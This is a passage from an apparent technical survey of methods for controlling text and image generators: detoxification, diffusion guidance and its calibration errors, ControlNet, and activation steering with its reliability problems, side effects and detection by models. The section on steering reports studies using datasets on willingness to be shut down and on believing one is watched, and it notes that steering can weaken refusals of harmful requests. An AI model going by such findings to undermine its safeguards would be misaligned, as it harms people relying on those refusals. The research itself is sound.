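A method that suppresses abusive text can also degrade text it was not meant to affect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They gave language models prompts that were in different dialects or mentioned different groups, then used programs and human raters to judge the continuations. Detoxification made the models less useful on African-American English and on text that mentioned minority identities.

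Xu and colleagues trace the damage to spurious correlations in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how guidance can amplify such a correlation. Suppose a harmless dialect word is three times as frequent in comments labelled toxic as in the others, perhaps because people often quote it in insults or because annotators misread it. Under GeDi's two codes, the word gets a non-toxicity score of 0.25, while a neutral word gets 0.5. At w = 3, guidance cuts the dialect word's probability relative to the neutral word to one-eighth of what it was. This steers the model away from the dialect's vocabulary even when it is continuing a sentence in that dialect.

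GeDi's developers, Krause and colleagues, found that it lowered GPT-2 XL's average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, while raters' scores for linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. This result is compatible with the previous finding, because a loss confined to one dialect could easily go unnoticed in an average over 100 samples.

Comparing two models, as GeDi and DExperts do, cancels whatever toxic and harmless comments have in common, which is why Liu and colleagues trained both of their models on comments from the same collection. The comparison doesn't cancel a dialect that is more frequent in one of the two sets, which is the case Xu and colleagues describe. Lowering w would reduce both the damage and the detoxification. Better labels address the cause, and Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, cite the study by Xu and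 colleagues alongside work on removing bias from toxicity detectors.

Detoxification can also reduce abuse unevenly across groups. PPLM's developers had GPT-2 continue openings that consisted of a group's name. With detoxification, the share of toxic continuations fell from 12% to 4% for "Jews" and from 10% to 6% for "Asians", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". The rise may be chance, but a lower average is still no evidence that toxicity fell for every group.

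### Guiding an image generator

A program can't list every possible picture and multiply each one's probability by a classifier score. It can use gradients instead. Taking logarithms in the guidance formula turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of that sum is

∇ log p_w(x | a) = ∇ log p(x) + w × ∇ log p(a | x)

The unknown constant p(a) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture. The first gradient, called the score, is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the picture more probable. A diffusion model already supplies it, since predicting the noise in a picture also gives the direction in which to remove it. The second gradient shows how to change the pixels so that a classifier assigns a higher probability to the wanted content.

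Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added this second term to the sampling steps and called the method classifier guidance. At each step their diffusion model predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner picture. The guided program draws that picture from a normal distribution with a shifted mean:

xₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ + s × Σ × ∇ log p(y | xₜ), Σ)

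Here y is the wanted class, such as "corgi", and s is the guidance scale. The classifier has to learn from noisy pictures because it must guide sampling usefully from the first steps.

Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to guide a model trained without class labels. At s = 1, the scale that follows from Bayes' rule, the classifier assigned the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, but the images did not look like that class. Larger scales fixed this and raised the classifier's probabilities to nearly 100%, though a high score from the same classifier that steered the images is weak evidence by itself.

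In a model that already received the class label, guidance raised precision, which reflects how realistic the pictures are, from 0.69 without guidance to 0.82 at guidance strength s = 1 and 0.88 at s = 10. Recall, which reflects how much of the variety of real pictures the model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then to 0.32, about half its original value.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the label, by blanking the label at random in a fraction of the training examples. At each sampling step the program runs the network twice and combines the two predictions:

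ε̃ = (1 + g) × ε(x, c) − g × ε(x)

The first prediction uses the label c, the second does not, and g is the strength of guidance. Guidance exaggerates the difference the label makes. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.5 at one pixel with the label and 0.3 without it. At g = 3 the program uses 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well beyond either prediction.

Classifier-free guidance resembles classifier guidance because of Bayes' rule. Since p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), the difference between the predictions with and without the label acts as the gradient of an implied classifier. GeDi and DExperts make a similar comparison for text. Ho and Salimans caution that the match is exact only for perfect predictions, so the difference computed by a real network may not be the gradient of any classifier. Because the network already receives the label, g = 0 corresponds to w = 1 in the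 original formula, and in general w = g + 1.

They measured the trade-off on 128 × 128 pixel images with two standard scores. The Fréchet inception distance compares a large set of generated images with real ones and gets worse if the generated images are poor or lack variety. The Inception score is high when a standard classifier can label the generated images confidently.

| Guidance strength g | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
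|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. As g rises, the pictures keep getting easier to recognise, but by g = 1 the distance is already slightly worse than with no guidance. No single setting is best, because the two scores measure different things. A high g suits someone who wants one clear picture of a corgi, but not someone building a varied collection of dog pictures. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours.

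Running the network twice roughly doubles the computation in each step. With equal compute, Ho and Salimans's model did slightly worse than classifier guidance, with a distance of 3.04 against 2.97. Its great advantage was simplicity, since it requires changing only one line of code in training and one in sampling. Ho and Salimans also warned that less variety could do harm in products where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

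### Control by drawing

Layouts are hard to specify in a prompt, and image models often get the number and position of objects wrong. Someone who wants a card leaning against the left side of a parcel could sketch two rectangles more easily than describe them. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) presented ControlNet, which lets the image model Stable Diffusion take such a sketch as input, with or without a text prompt. ControlNet also accepts object outlines, depth maps, maps that label what each region shows, and stick figures of human poses.

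ControlNet leaves the original model's parameters fixed. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) describes it as adding a trainable copy of the model's 12 encoding blocks and one middle block. The copy processes the drawing and passes its results to the original through connections whose weights all start at zero, so at the beginning of training the combined system produces exactly what Stable Diffusion would produce alone. Training then increases the copy's influence gradually, which prevents random values from a new network from disrupting the original model. Zhang and colleagues report that training is robust with fewer than 50,000 examples and with more than a million.

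Guidance strengthens the effect of a condition the model was already trained to follow, whereas ControlNet adds training for a new kind of condition, such as a drawing. A tester can also check the generated picture more precisely against a drawing than against the word "left" in a prompt.

### Why strong guidance misses its stated target

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that guided sampling does not generally produce the distribution of finished pictures that the guidance formula describes. To reach that distribution, each intermediate step should follow the score of the target distribution with noise added. Guided sampling instead adds noise to the labelled and unlabelled distributions separately and then combines their scores. The results differ because adding noise to a distribution and raising it to a power do not commute.

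In the first example, each picture has only one pixel. Its value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 without a label, and variance 1 with the label. At w = 3, the formula gives a target with variance 0.5. Adding noise with variance 1 should raise the target's variance to 1.5. But combining the two noisy distributions with the formula gives a precision (the reciprocal of the variance) of 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6, and so a variance of 1.2. At this noise level, the program steers towards too narrow a distribution.

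The final error depends on the sampler. One standard sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at every step, while another, DDIM, is deterministic once it has its starting noise. Without guidance they produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran's formulas show what happens with guidance:

| Strength w | Variance of the target | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
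| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

These figures assume perfect noise predictions, so better training would not remove the error. At w = 7, the deterministic sampler's output has a sixteenth of the intended variance. In a second example, with two separate clusters of values, guidance also shifts the output's average, and DDIM produces a lopsided distribution.

The guidance weight w is a poorly calibrated control. The same setting has different effects with the two samplers, and neither result matches the formula. The pictures may still be good, since people choose w by looking at the results, and Bradley and Nakkiran stress that perceived quality is not the same as closeness to a given distribution. They also note that the two samplers seem to behave similarly in practice, but their examples do not explain why.

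In the limit of very small steps, each step of guided DDPM is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the labelled distribution followed by a small random correction towards a sharper distribution. When the guidance strength w is set, the sharper distribution has strength 2w − 1 (5 when w is 3, for example), but each correction is too short to reach it.

### Correcting the error with many weighted copies

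Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the usual guided steps and correct their result. The program generates many pictures at once, called particles, and keeps a running weight for each. During a short time dt, a particle's log-weight grows by

(σ² / 2) × w × (w − 1) × ‖∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)‖² dt

where σ sets the amount of noise and the last factor measures how much the labelled and unlabelled scores disagree. From time to time the program draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, which duplicates heavy ones and discards light ones. A particle whose log-weight is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to survive.

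The one-pixel example shows why this helps. Guidance had made the distribution too narrow. The two scores differ more when the pixel's value is further from zero, so particles far from zero gain weight and the distribution widens again. With perfect scores, the variance at w = 3 would approach the intended 0.50 as the number of particles grows. At w = 1 the weights never change because there is no error to correct.

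The program has already computed both scores for the guidance, so the weights take almost no extra compute. Most of the added compute goes to running many particles. *BayesFP* (2026) notes that over long runs, a few particles tend to collect most of the weight. If one of eight particles has 90% of the weight, the program generates eight pictures but effectively uses little more than one. Strong guidance probably makes this worse, because the factor w(w − 1) rises from 6 at w = 3 to 42 at w = 7. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) adds that the method has a weaker justification for deterministic samplers, which have the larger error in the one-pixel example.

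Skreta and colleagues report that the correction improved classifier-free guidance for text-to-image generation, as well as the design of molecules with several desired properties. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extended the mathematics from a few particular formulas to almost any combination of diffusion models. Their samples closely matched the known answer for normal distributions, and the method also worked on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits that are far simpler than the images commercial generators produce. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to text diffusion models that fill in masked tokens under a constraint.

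### Which methods remain in use

Classifier-free guidance has lasted better than other guidance methods. Bradley and Nakkiran wrote in 2024 that almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models used it, and Mattar and Freedman still treated it as a standard case in October 2026. Both accounts describe research practice, so they don't show whether any particular commercial product uses it.

Classifier guidance is now used mainly as part of a broader family of methods that steer towards a reward. Mattar and Freedman describe their common aim as maximizing the expected reward r(x) minus a penalty, weighted by κ, for moving away from the original model p(x). The optimal distribution is proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x) / κ). If the reward is the logarithm of p(a | x), this gives the guidance formula with w = 1/κ. The reward can also be something no image classifier measures, such as how strongly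 a molecule binds to its target.

For text, DExperts was still used as a comparison method in 2025, when *UniDetox* tested it on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, open models from 2022 and 2023. Its results varied from model to model. Putting a safety instruction before the prompt did worse. It had a limited effect on OPT, failed to detoxify the other two and sharply reduced the variety of the text. Newer chatbots have far more training in following instructions, so this is weak evidence of how they would respond.

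PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE are now useful mainly for their ideas. A user can ask a modern chatbot for formal text in plain words, while all three methods need access to the model's token probabilities, and PPLM also needs its activations. Activation steering keeps PPLM's central idea of changing the model's activations, but usually does so with a vector computed once in advance instead of a gradient computed for every token.

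## Activation steering and how reliably it works

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while the model writes. The vector is computed from a set of examples. The method requires no retraining and no extra words in the prompt.

### From pairs of examples to a vector

The most widely tested recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the wanted attribute. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with short-sightedness. A question offers 100 dollars after a week (option A) or 10 dollars right now (option B). One text ends with the short-sighted answer, B, and the other ends with A. The program then takes four steps:

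1. It runs both texts through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the answer token. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chatbot from 2023, that means 4,096 numbers per text.
2. It subtracts the numbers for answer A from those for answer B.
3. It does the same for a few hundred questions and averages the differences. The average is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes, it multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at the same layer.

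In symbols,

v = (1/N) × Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

a′ = a + λ × v

Here a(x, y) is the activation for question x with answer y, where y⁺ is an answer that shows the attribute and y⁻ is one that doesn't. The number of pairs is N, and the steering strength is λ. A negative λ pushes the model away from the attribute.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for formal letters and (1, 2) for informal ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the formal average.

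The difference within a single pair also reflects the particular question, and averaging over many pairs cancels much of that effect. Braun found that for most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs pointed in almost the same direction as one computed from 500.

### Learned vectors and labelled features

Gradient descent can also find a steering vector. Braun describes 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues, who started with a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it so that adding it made GPT-2 more likely to write a chosen sentence. With the resulting vectors, GPT-2 reproduced the chosen sentences almost perfectly, and the technique could also change a text's sentiment. This method optimizes the vector directly for the desired output, whereas a mean difference only captures which activations accompany the attribute. A mean difference takes less computation, though, because it only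 requires running the model on the examples.

A third source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has its own direction and usually a label, such as "culinary terms". A program can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations, as Anthropic did in its 2024 demonstration Golden Gate Claude. This method requires an autoencoder trained on that model, but no contrasting examples. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that automatically generated labels are unreliable for many features.

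### Choosing the layer, the token and the strength

Developers mostly choose the layer by testing. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer on questions set aside for this. The best layer was nearly the same for all the behaviours they checked: layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

How well a steering vector works depends heavily on which tokens' activations it is built from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors from different parts of the example texts and used them to make three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse a request or talk nonsense. Vectors built from the last token of an instruction, just before the model would start to answer, had an average success rate of 48%, compared with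 20% for vectors built from activations averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. They conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text already showing the behaviour is a poorer source. Both rates are for the best layer and strength found in a search, so a user who searched less would probably do worse.

Steering must be strong enough to have a visible effect without ruining the text. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, discarded settings that scored below 75 out of 100 for coherence, and kept the one with the strongest effect. They then repeated the search around it in steps of 0.1. The chosen setting applies only to one vector in one model. A strength of 2 for formality has no fixed relation to a strength of 2 for humour,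 so strength is badly calibrated in the sense introduced earlier. Ogasawara, Oozeer and Abdullah (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, address this by setting the activations to a requested level of the trait, whereas ordinary steering shifts them by a fixed amount from their current level.

Steering can work by changing only one number in an activation. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), Feng, Li and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat on yes-or-no questions, which it answered correctly 70.5% of the time without steering. Changing all 128 numbers in one component raised this to 73.7% with the better of two existing methods. Changing just one of those numbers raised it to 74.5%, though changing certain others lowered the model's accuracy. The best of the 32 numbers tried will look good partly by luck, but the spread in results suggests that an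 ordinary steering vector mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

### The first systematic test of reliability

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues asked how often a vector works on an individual input. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most with 1,000 questions, on topics such as political views, personality traits, flattery and willingness to be shut down. For each dataset, they computed a vector from some of the questions and tested it on others, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

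Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering using the model's logits, which are its raw scores for possible next tokens. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line, the steering slope, is the change in logit difference per unit of strength. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

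Two made-up inputs show why averages can hide this:

| Strength | Logit difference, first input | Logit difference, second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first input has a slope of 1.5, and steering at full strength raises the probability of the wanted answer (counting only the two options) from 62% to 88%. The second has a slope of −0.5, and the same vector at full strength lowers that probability from 62% to 50%. The average slope is 0.5, so the vector would look modestly successful in a study that reported only the average.

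Tan and colleagues found that slopes varied widely between inputs in every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. A new search on the worst datasets found almost the same best layers, so a poor choice of layer did not cause these failures.

Part of the variation came from the form of the answers. In some datasets the vector worked better when the wanted answer was option A, and in others when it was option B. It also tended to work better when the wanted answer was "Yes". Suppose each unit of strength adds 0.5 towards the behaviour and 1 towards the word "Yes". An input whose wanted answer is "Yes" then has a slope of 1.5, and one whose wanted answer is "No" has a slope of −0.5. These match the slopes of the two inputs in the table. The bias remained even though Tan and colleagues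 had balanced the answer options in the examples used to build each vector. In many datasets, answer format left much of the variation unexplained.

They also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. For a dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, they added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the system prompt or the user's message. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean an identical order). But the vectors worked less well on average under the new prompts, and a few failed. Transfer tended to be better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

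Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were largely easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. The ranking of behaviours was also similar between Gemma 2 2B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Tan and colleagues infer that steering success depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model.

### Why some behaviours resist steering

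Braun looked for the cause in the examples, using 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the activations predicted which datasets steering would work poorly on.

One factor in steerability is how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two differences of length 1 that point 60 degrees apart have an average of length 0.87, which represents both fairly well. At 170 degrees apart, they nearly cancel, and their average has a length of only 0.09. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average difference vector. In the least steerable,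 it was more than four times as long, so the differences had mostly cancelled out.

The other property is how well the vector separates the examples that show the behaviour from those that don't. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²) / 2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of the two groups along the line, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 1, d′ is 2, and for bell-shaped groups about 16% of each lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

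Braun argues that steering is unreliable because a steering vector applies the same shift to every input, which works only if the model represents the behaviour along roughly one direction. Better training prompts did not seem to help. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. The vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, but all seven kinds moved 29–43% of inputs the wrong way, and none was clearly best.

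That result is hard to reconcile with the large effect of token choice in Ye and colleagues' experiments, because some of Braun's prompts also ended just before the answer. But Braun kept the layer and strength fixed and scored two-option answers, while Ye and colleagues searched for the best settings and scored free text.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in free text from Llama 3.1 8B and found no relation between the separation of the examples and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.05). This is compatible with Braun's second predictor because they measured the gap between the groups of examples without dividing by the spread within each group. The same gap can mean clean separation if the spread is small or heavy overlap if it is large.

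Some newer evidence supports the idea that steering success is predictable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between its own predictor and the steering effect on 24 standardised concept families. Each test measured the probability of a particular next word, an even narrower outcome than a choice between two answers.

### What two-option questions leave open

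Tan and colleagues chose two-option questions because free text has no objective measure of success. With these questions, a program can compute the exact effect of steering on thousands of inputs at seven strengths, without a judge. The results are therefore good evidence that the same vector can have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that effects on such questions generally correlate with effects on free text.

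The clerk's apology, however, is free text with no option A or B. Part of the unreliability that Tan and colleagues found comes from answer formats that a letter doesn't have, so the share of reversals could be lower in free text. But a letter also gives the model many more chances to drift, which could raise that share. A logit difference at a single token can't show whether 200 words stay coherent or whether formality fades after the first sentence. The slope also doesn't measure whether the answer changes. Moving the logit difference from −6 to −4 is a large effect, but the model will still almost always give the unwanted answer.

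In tests on free text, some attributes were also easier to steer than others. Subbiah and colleagues computed steering vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest to steer in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the ten hardest. A vector that shifts every token in the same way seems to suit attributes that affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

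When Subbiah and colleagues switched from short general questions to writing summaries and emails, many of the vectors lost much of their effect, especially for summaries, but the tweet-style vector worked much better on the new task. A company that tuned a vector on general questions would need to test it again on actual apologies.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors for 67 behaviours in free text from Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a language model as judge. The vectors reliably shifted the behaviour they targeted for 52 of the 67 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. This is more encouraging than the two-option results, but the test averaged over prompts, which could again hide reversals on individual prompts.

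### Side effects

Steering more strongly doesn't always produce more of the attribute. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the wanted trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. At high strengths the model stopped answering the question. Tests on SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), also showed that greater strength eventually hurts fluency and instruction following. For vectors built from autoencoder features, *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reports that abilities remain largely intact at low strengths and deteriorate as strength rises. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes coherence loss in a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, under uniform steering.

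A common explanation for why large steering shifts reduce a model's abilities is that they push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, so those layers process them badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this idea, but it assumes the loss of ability rather than deriving it.

Standard tests can miss the early loss of coherence that steering causes. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the IFEval score of a steered Qwen2.5 7B did not reveal the early stages of this loss. A company that checked only sentence counts could therefore approve a steering strength that already makes its letters ramble. In the same paper, the model lost coherence sooner when steered towards an extreme persona than when steered towards neutral behaviour.

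Side effects also occur at strengths that leave the text readable. Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at five strengths within its safe range, generated about 128,000 replies per model and had a judge score every reply for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others on average. These effects were typically a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the largest on Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point. Steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular directions and not simply from disturbing the model.

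About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, so a vector meant to shorten the clerk's apology might also remove explanation and offers of help. The effects were often lopsided. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs, as in this example.

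This asymmetry undermines a common safety check, which assumes that two vectors won't interfere if they point in different directions. Similarity is the same whether you compare A with B or B with A, so it can't predict when they have opposite effects on each other. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered text to estimate how a vector's effect travels through later layers. For the largest predicted side effects, the estimates had the right direction 68–78% of the time. They can help decide what to test but can't replace testing. Ong and colleagues also note that steering towards harmless goals, such as an output style, can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

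*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes one way to limit such changes. Its method makes the least disruptive adjustment that turns an activation towards the steering vector by a specified amount and keeps the activation's length the same.

### Steering several attributes at once

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) cautions that adding steering vectors for two attributes can create conflicting directions and weaken both attributes. Suppose a clerk wants an apology that is both formal and short, the formality vector is (1, 0), and the brevity vector is (0.6, 0.8). Adding both shifts the activation by 1.6 in the formality direction instead of 1, so the apology becomes more formal than requested.

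Ogasawara and colleagues remove this overlap by making the vectors orthogonal (at right angles). In the example, subtracting the shared part from the brevity vector leaves (0, 0.8), so the sum shifts the first number by exactly 1. They report that this lets a model show one trait without inducing the others. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that plain addition also works reliably for three attributes, including output language and conciseness, if each vector has its own well-chosen layer and strength.

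Subbiah and colleagues tested both ideas, along with two kinds of averaging, on up to four writing preferences. Every method lost much of its effect as they added vectors. Each also involved a tradeoff between expressing the preferences and staying coherent, and its settings had to be retuned for each case. The choice of attributes may explain some of the disagreement, since a reply's language and length probably conflict less than four styles applied to the same sentences. Ong and colleagues' results suggest another reason. If the directions of two vectors explain less than a quarter of their side effects, putting them at right angles can't remove most of the interference.

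### Models that recover from steering or notice it

Large models sometimes correct themselves during activation steering. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical topics while boosting an unrelated autoencoder feature in each case. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability with a feature for body positions boosted, it began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. A judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

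Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered replies and improved in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8% of steered replies. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 replies generated without steering contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models, and they count only recoveries that are explicit in the text.

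Much of the correction seems to be a reaction to the text already written. When an unsteered model had to continue an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did in the same test. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the recent on-topic words accounted for only about half of the improvement. Adding one instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama 3.3 70B's recovery rate to 14.8%.

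This resistance is so far only a small problem for steering. The experiment deliberately used irrelevant topics, at strengths that spoiled most first attempts. A vector for formality wouldn't take the letter off topic, so it would probably trigger fewer corrections.

Researchers disagree more about whether models can notice the steering itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Lindsey, who added vectors for particular concepts to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and asked whether they detected an "injected thought" and what it was about. The models succeeded about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported an injected thought when no vector had been added.

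*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for why a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, seemed aware of being steered. Steering made it more likely to answer "Yes" to any question, including "Can humans breathe underwater?", and this shift fully explained its apparent awareness. Checking for false alarms when no vector is applied doesn't rule this out, because the shift occurs only under steering. Naming the right concept isn't conclusive either, because the vector itself makes the model more likely to mention that concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise finds no evidence that such reports track changes to a model's activations. These objections are based mainly on studies of other models and don't settle whether Claude is aware of being steered.

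Models can be trained to detect activation steering. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report when a steering vector had been added to their activations, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 1.7% to 86.9% for Llama 3 70B, with no false alarms. However, the models had learned to recognise certain directions, and they missed vectors built by methods that produced very different directions.

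Detecting the steering did not help the trained models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers more often than the originals. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 40% in the trained version, up from 14% in the original. One reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and stated the wrong answer clearly. Someone who tests a model with steering can't assume that the model is unable to detect the vector, but steering can still work when the model detects it.

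### Larger models

Results conflict on whether larger models are easier to steer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which covered one behaviour, found that steering had less effect on larger Llama 2 models and suggested that their additional layers drown out the vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. Llama 2 starts at 7 billion parameters, about where the Pythia results end, so the effect of steering could rise with size and then fall. Differences in training and in the tasks could equally explain the conflict.

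Apart from the two Claude models, the largest models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Outside researchers can't add vectors to a model if its developer keeps the activations private. The best evidence on scale is Tan and colleagues' finding that the ranking of behaviours by how hard they are to steer stayed roughly the same from 2 to 70 billion parameters, though this finding comes from two-option questions.

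## Direct comparisons of prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering

The parcel company could get formal apologies by asking for them in the prompt, by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on formal letters, or by adding a steering vector. Separate studies can't show which method works best because they used different attributes, models and scorers. Several teams have therefore compared the methods on the same tasks, mostly with open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

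### How AxBench scores a reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. It sampled 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder feature labels for each of four tasks, which covered two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. Most methods learned each concept from up to 144 short texts, half of which contained it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept, which was added before the user's request.

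A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (C), whether it related to the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. With an ordinary average, ratings of 2, 2 and 0 would give 1.33, so a model could score well with fluent answers that never mentioned the concept.

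In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave the reply 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which produced an overall score of 1.5. In another example, a model steered towards China answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 0 because it ignored the question.

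The lowest score above zero is 1, which a reply gets when all three of its ratings are 1. An average of 0.17 therefore means that at most 17% of replies scored above zero.

### Prompting led, and autoencoders trailed

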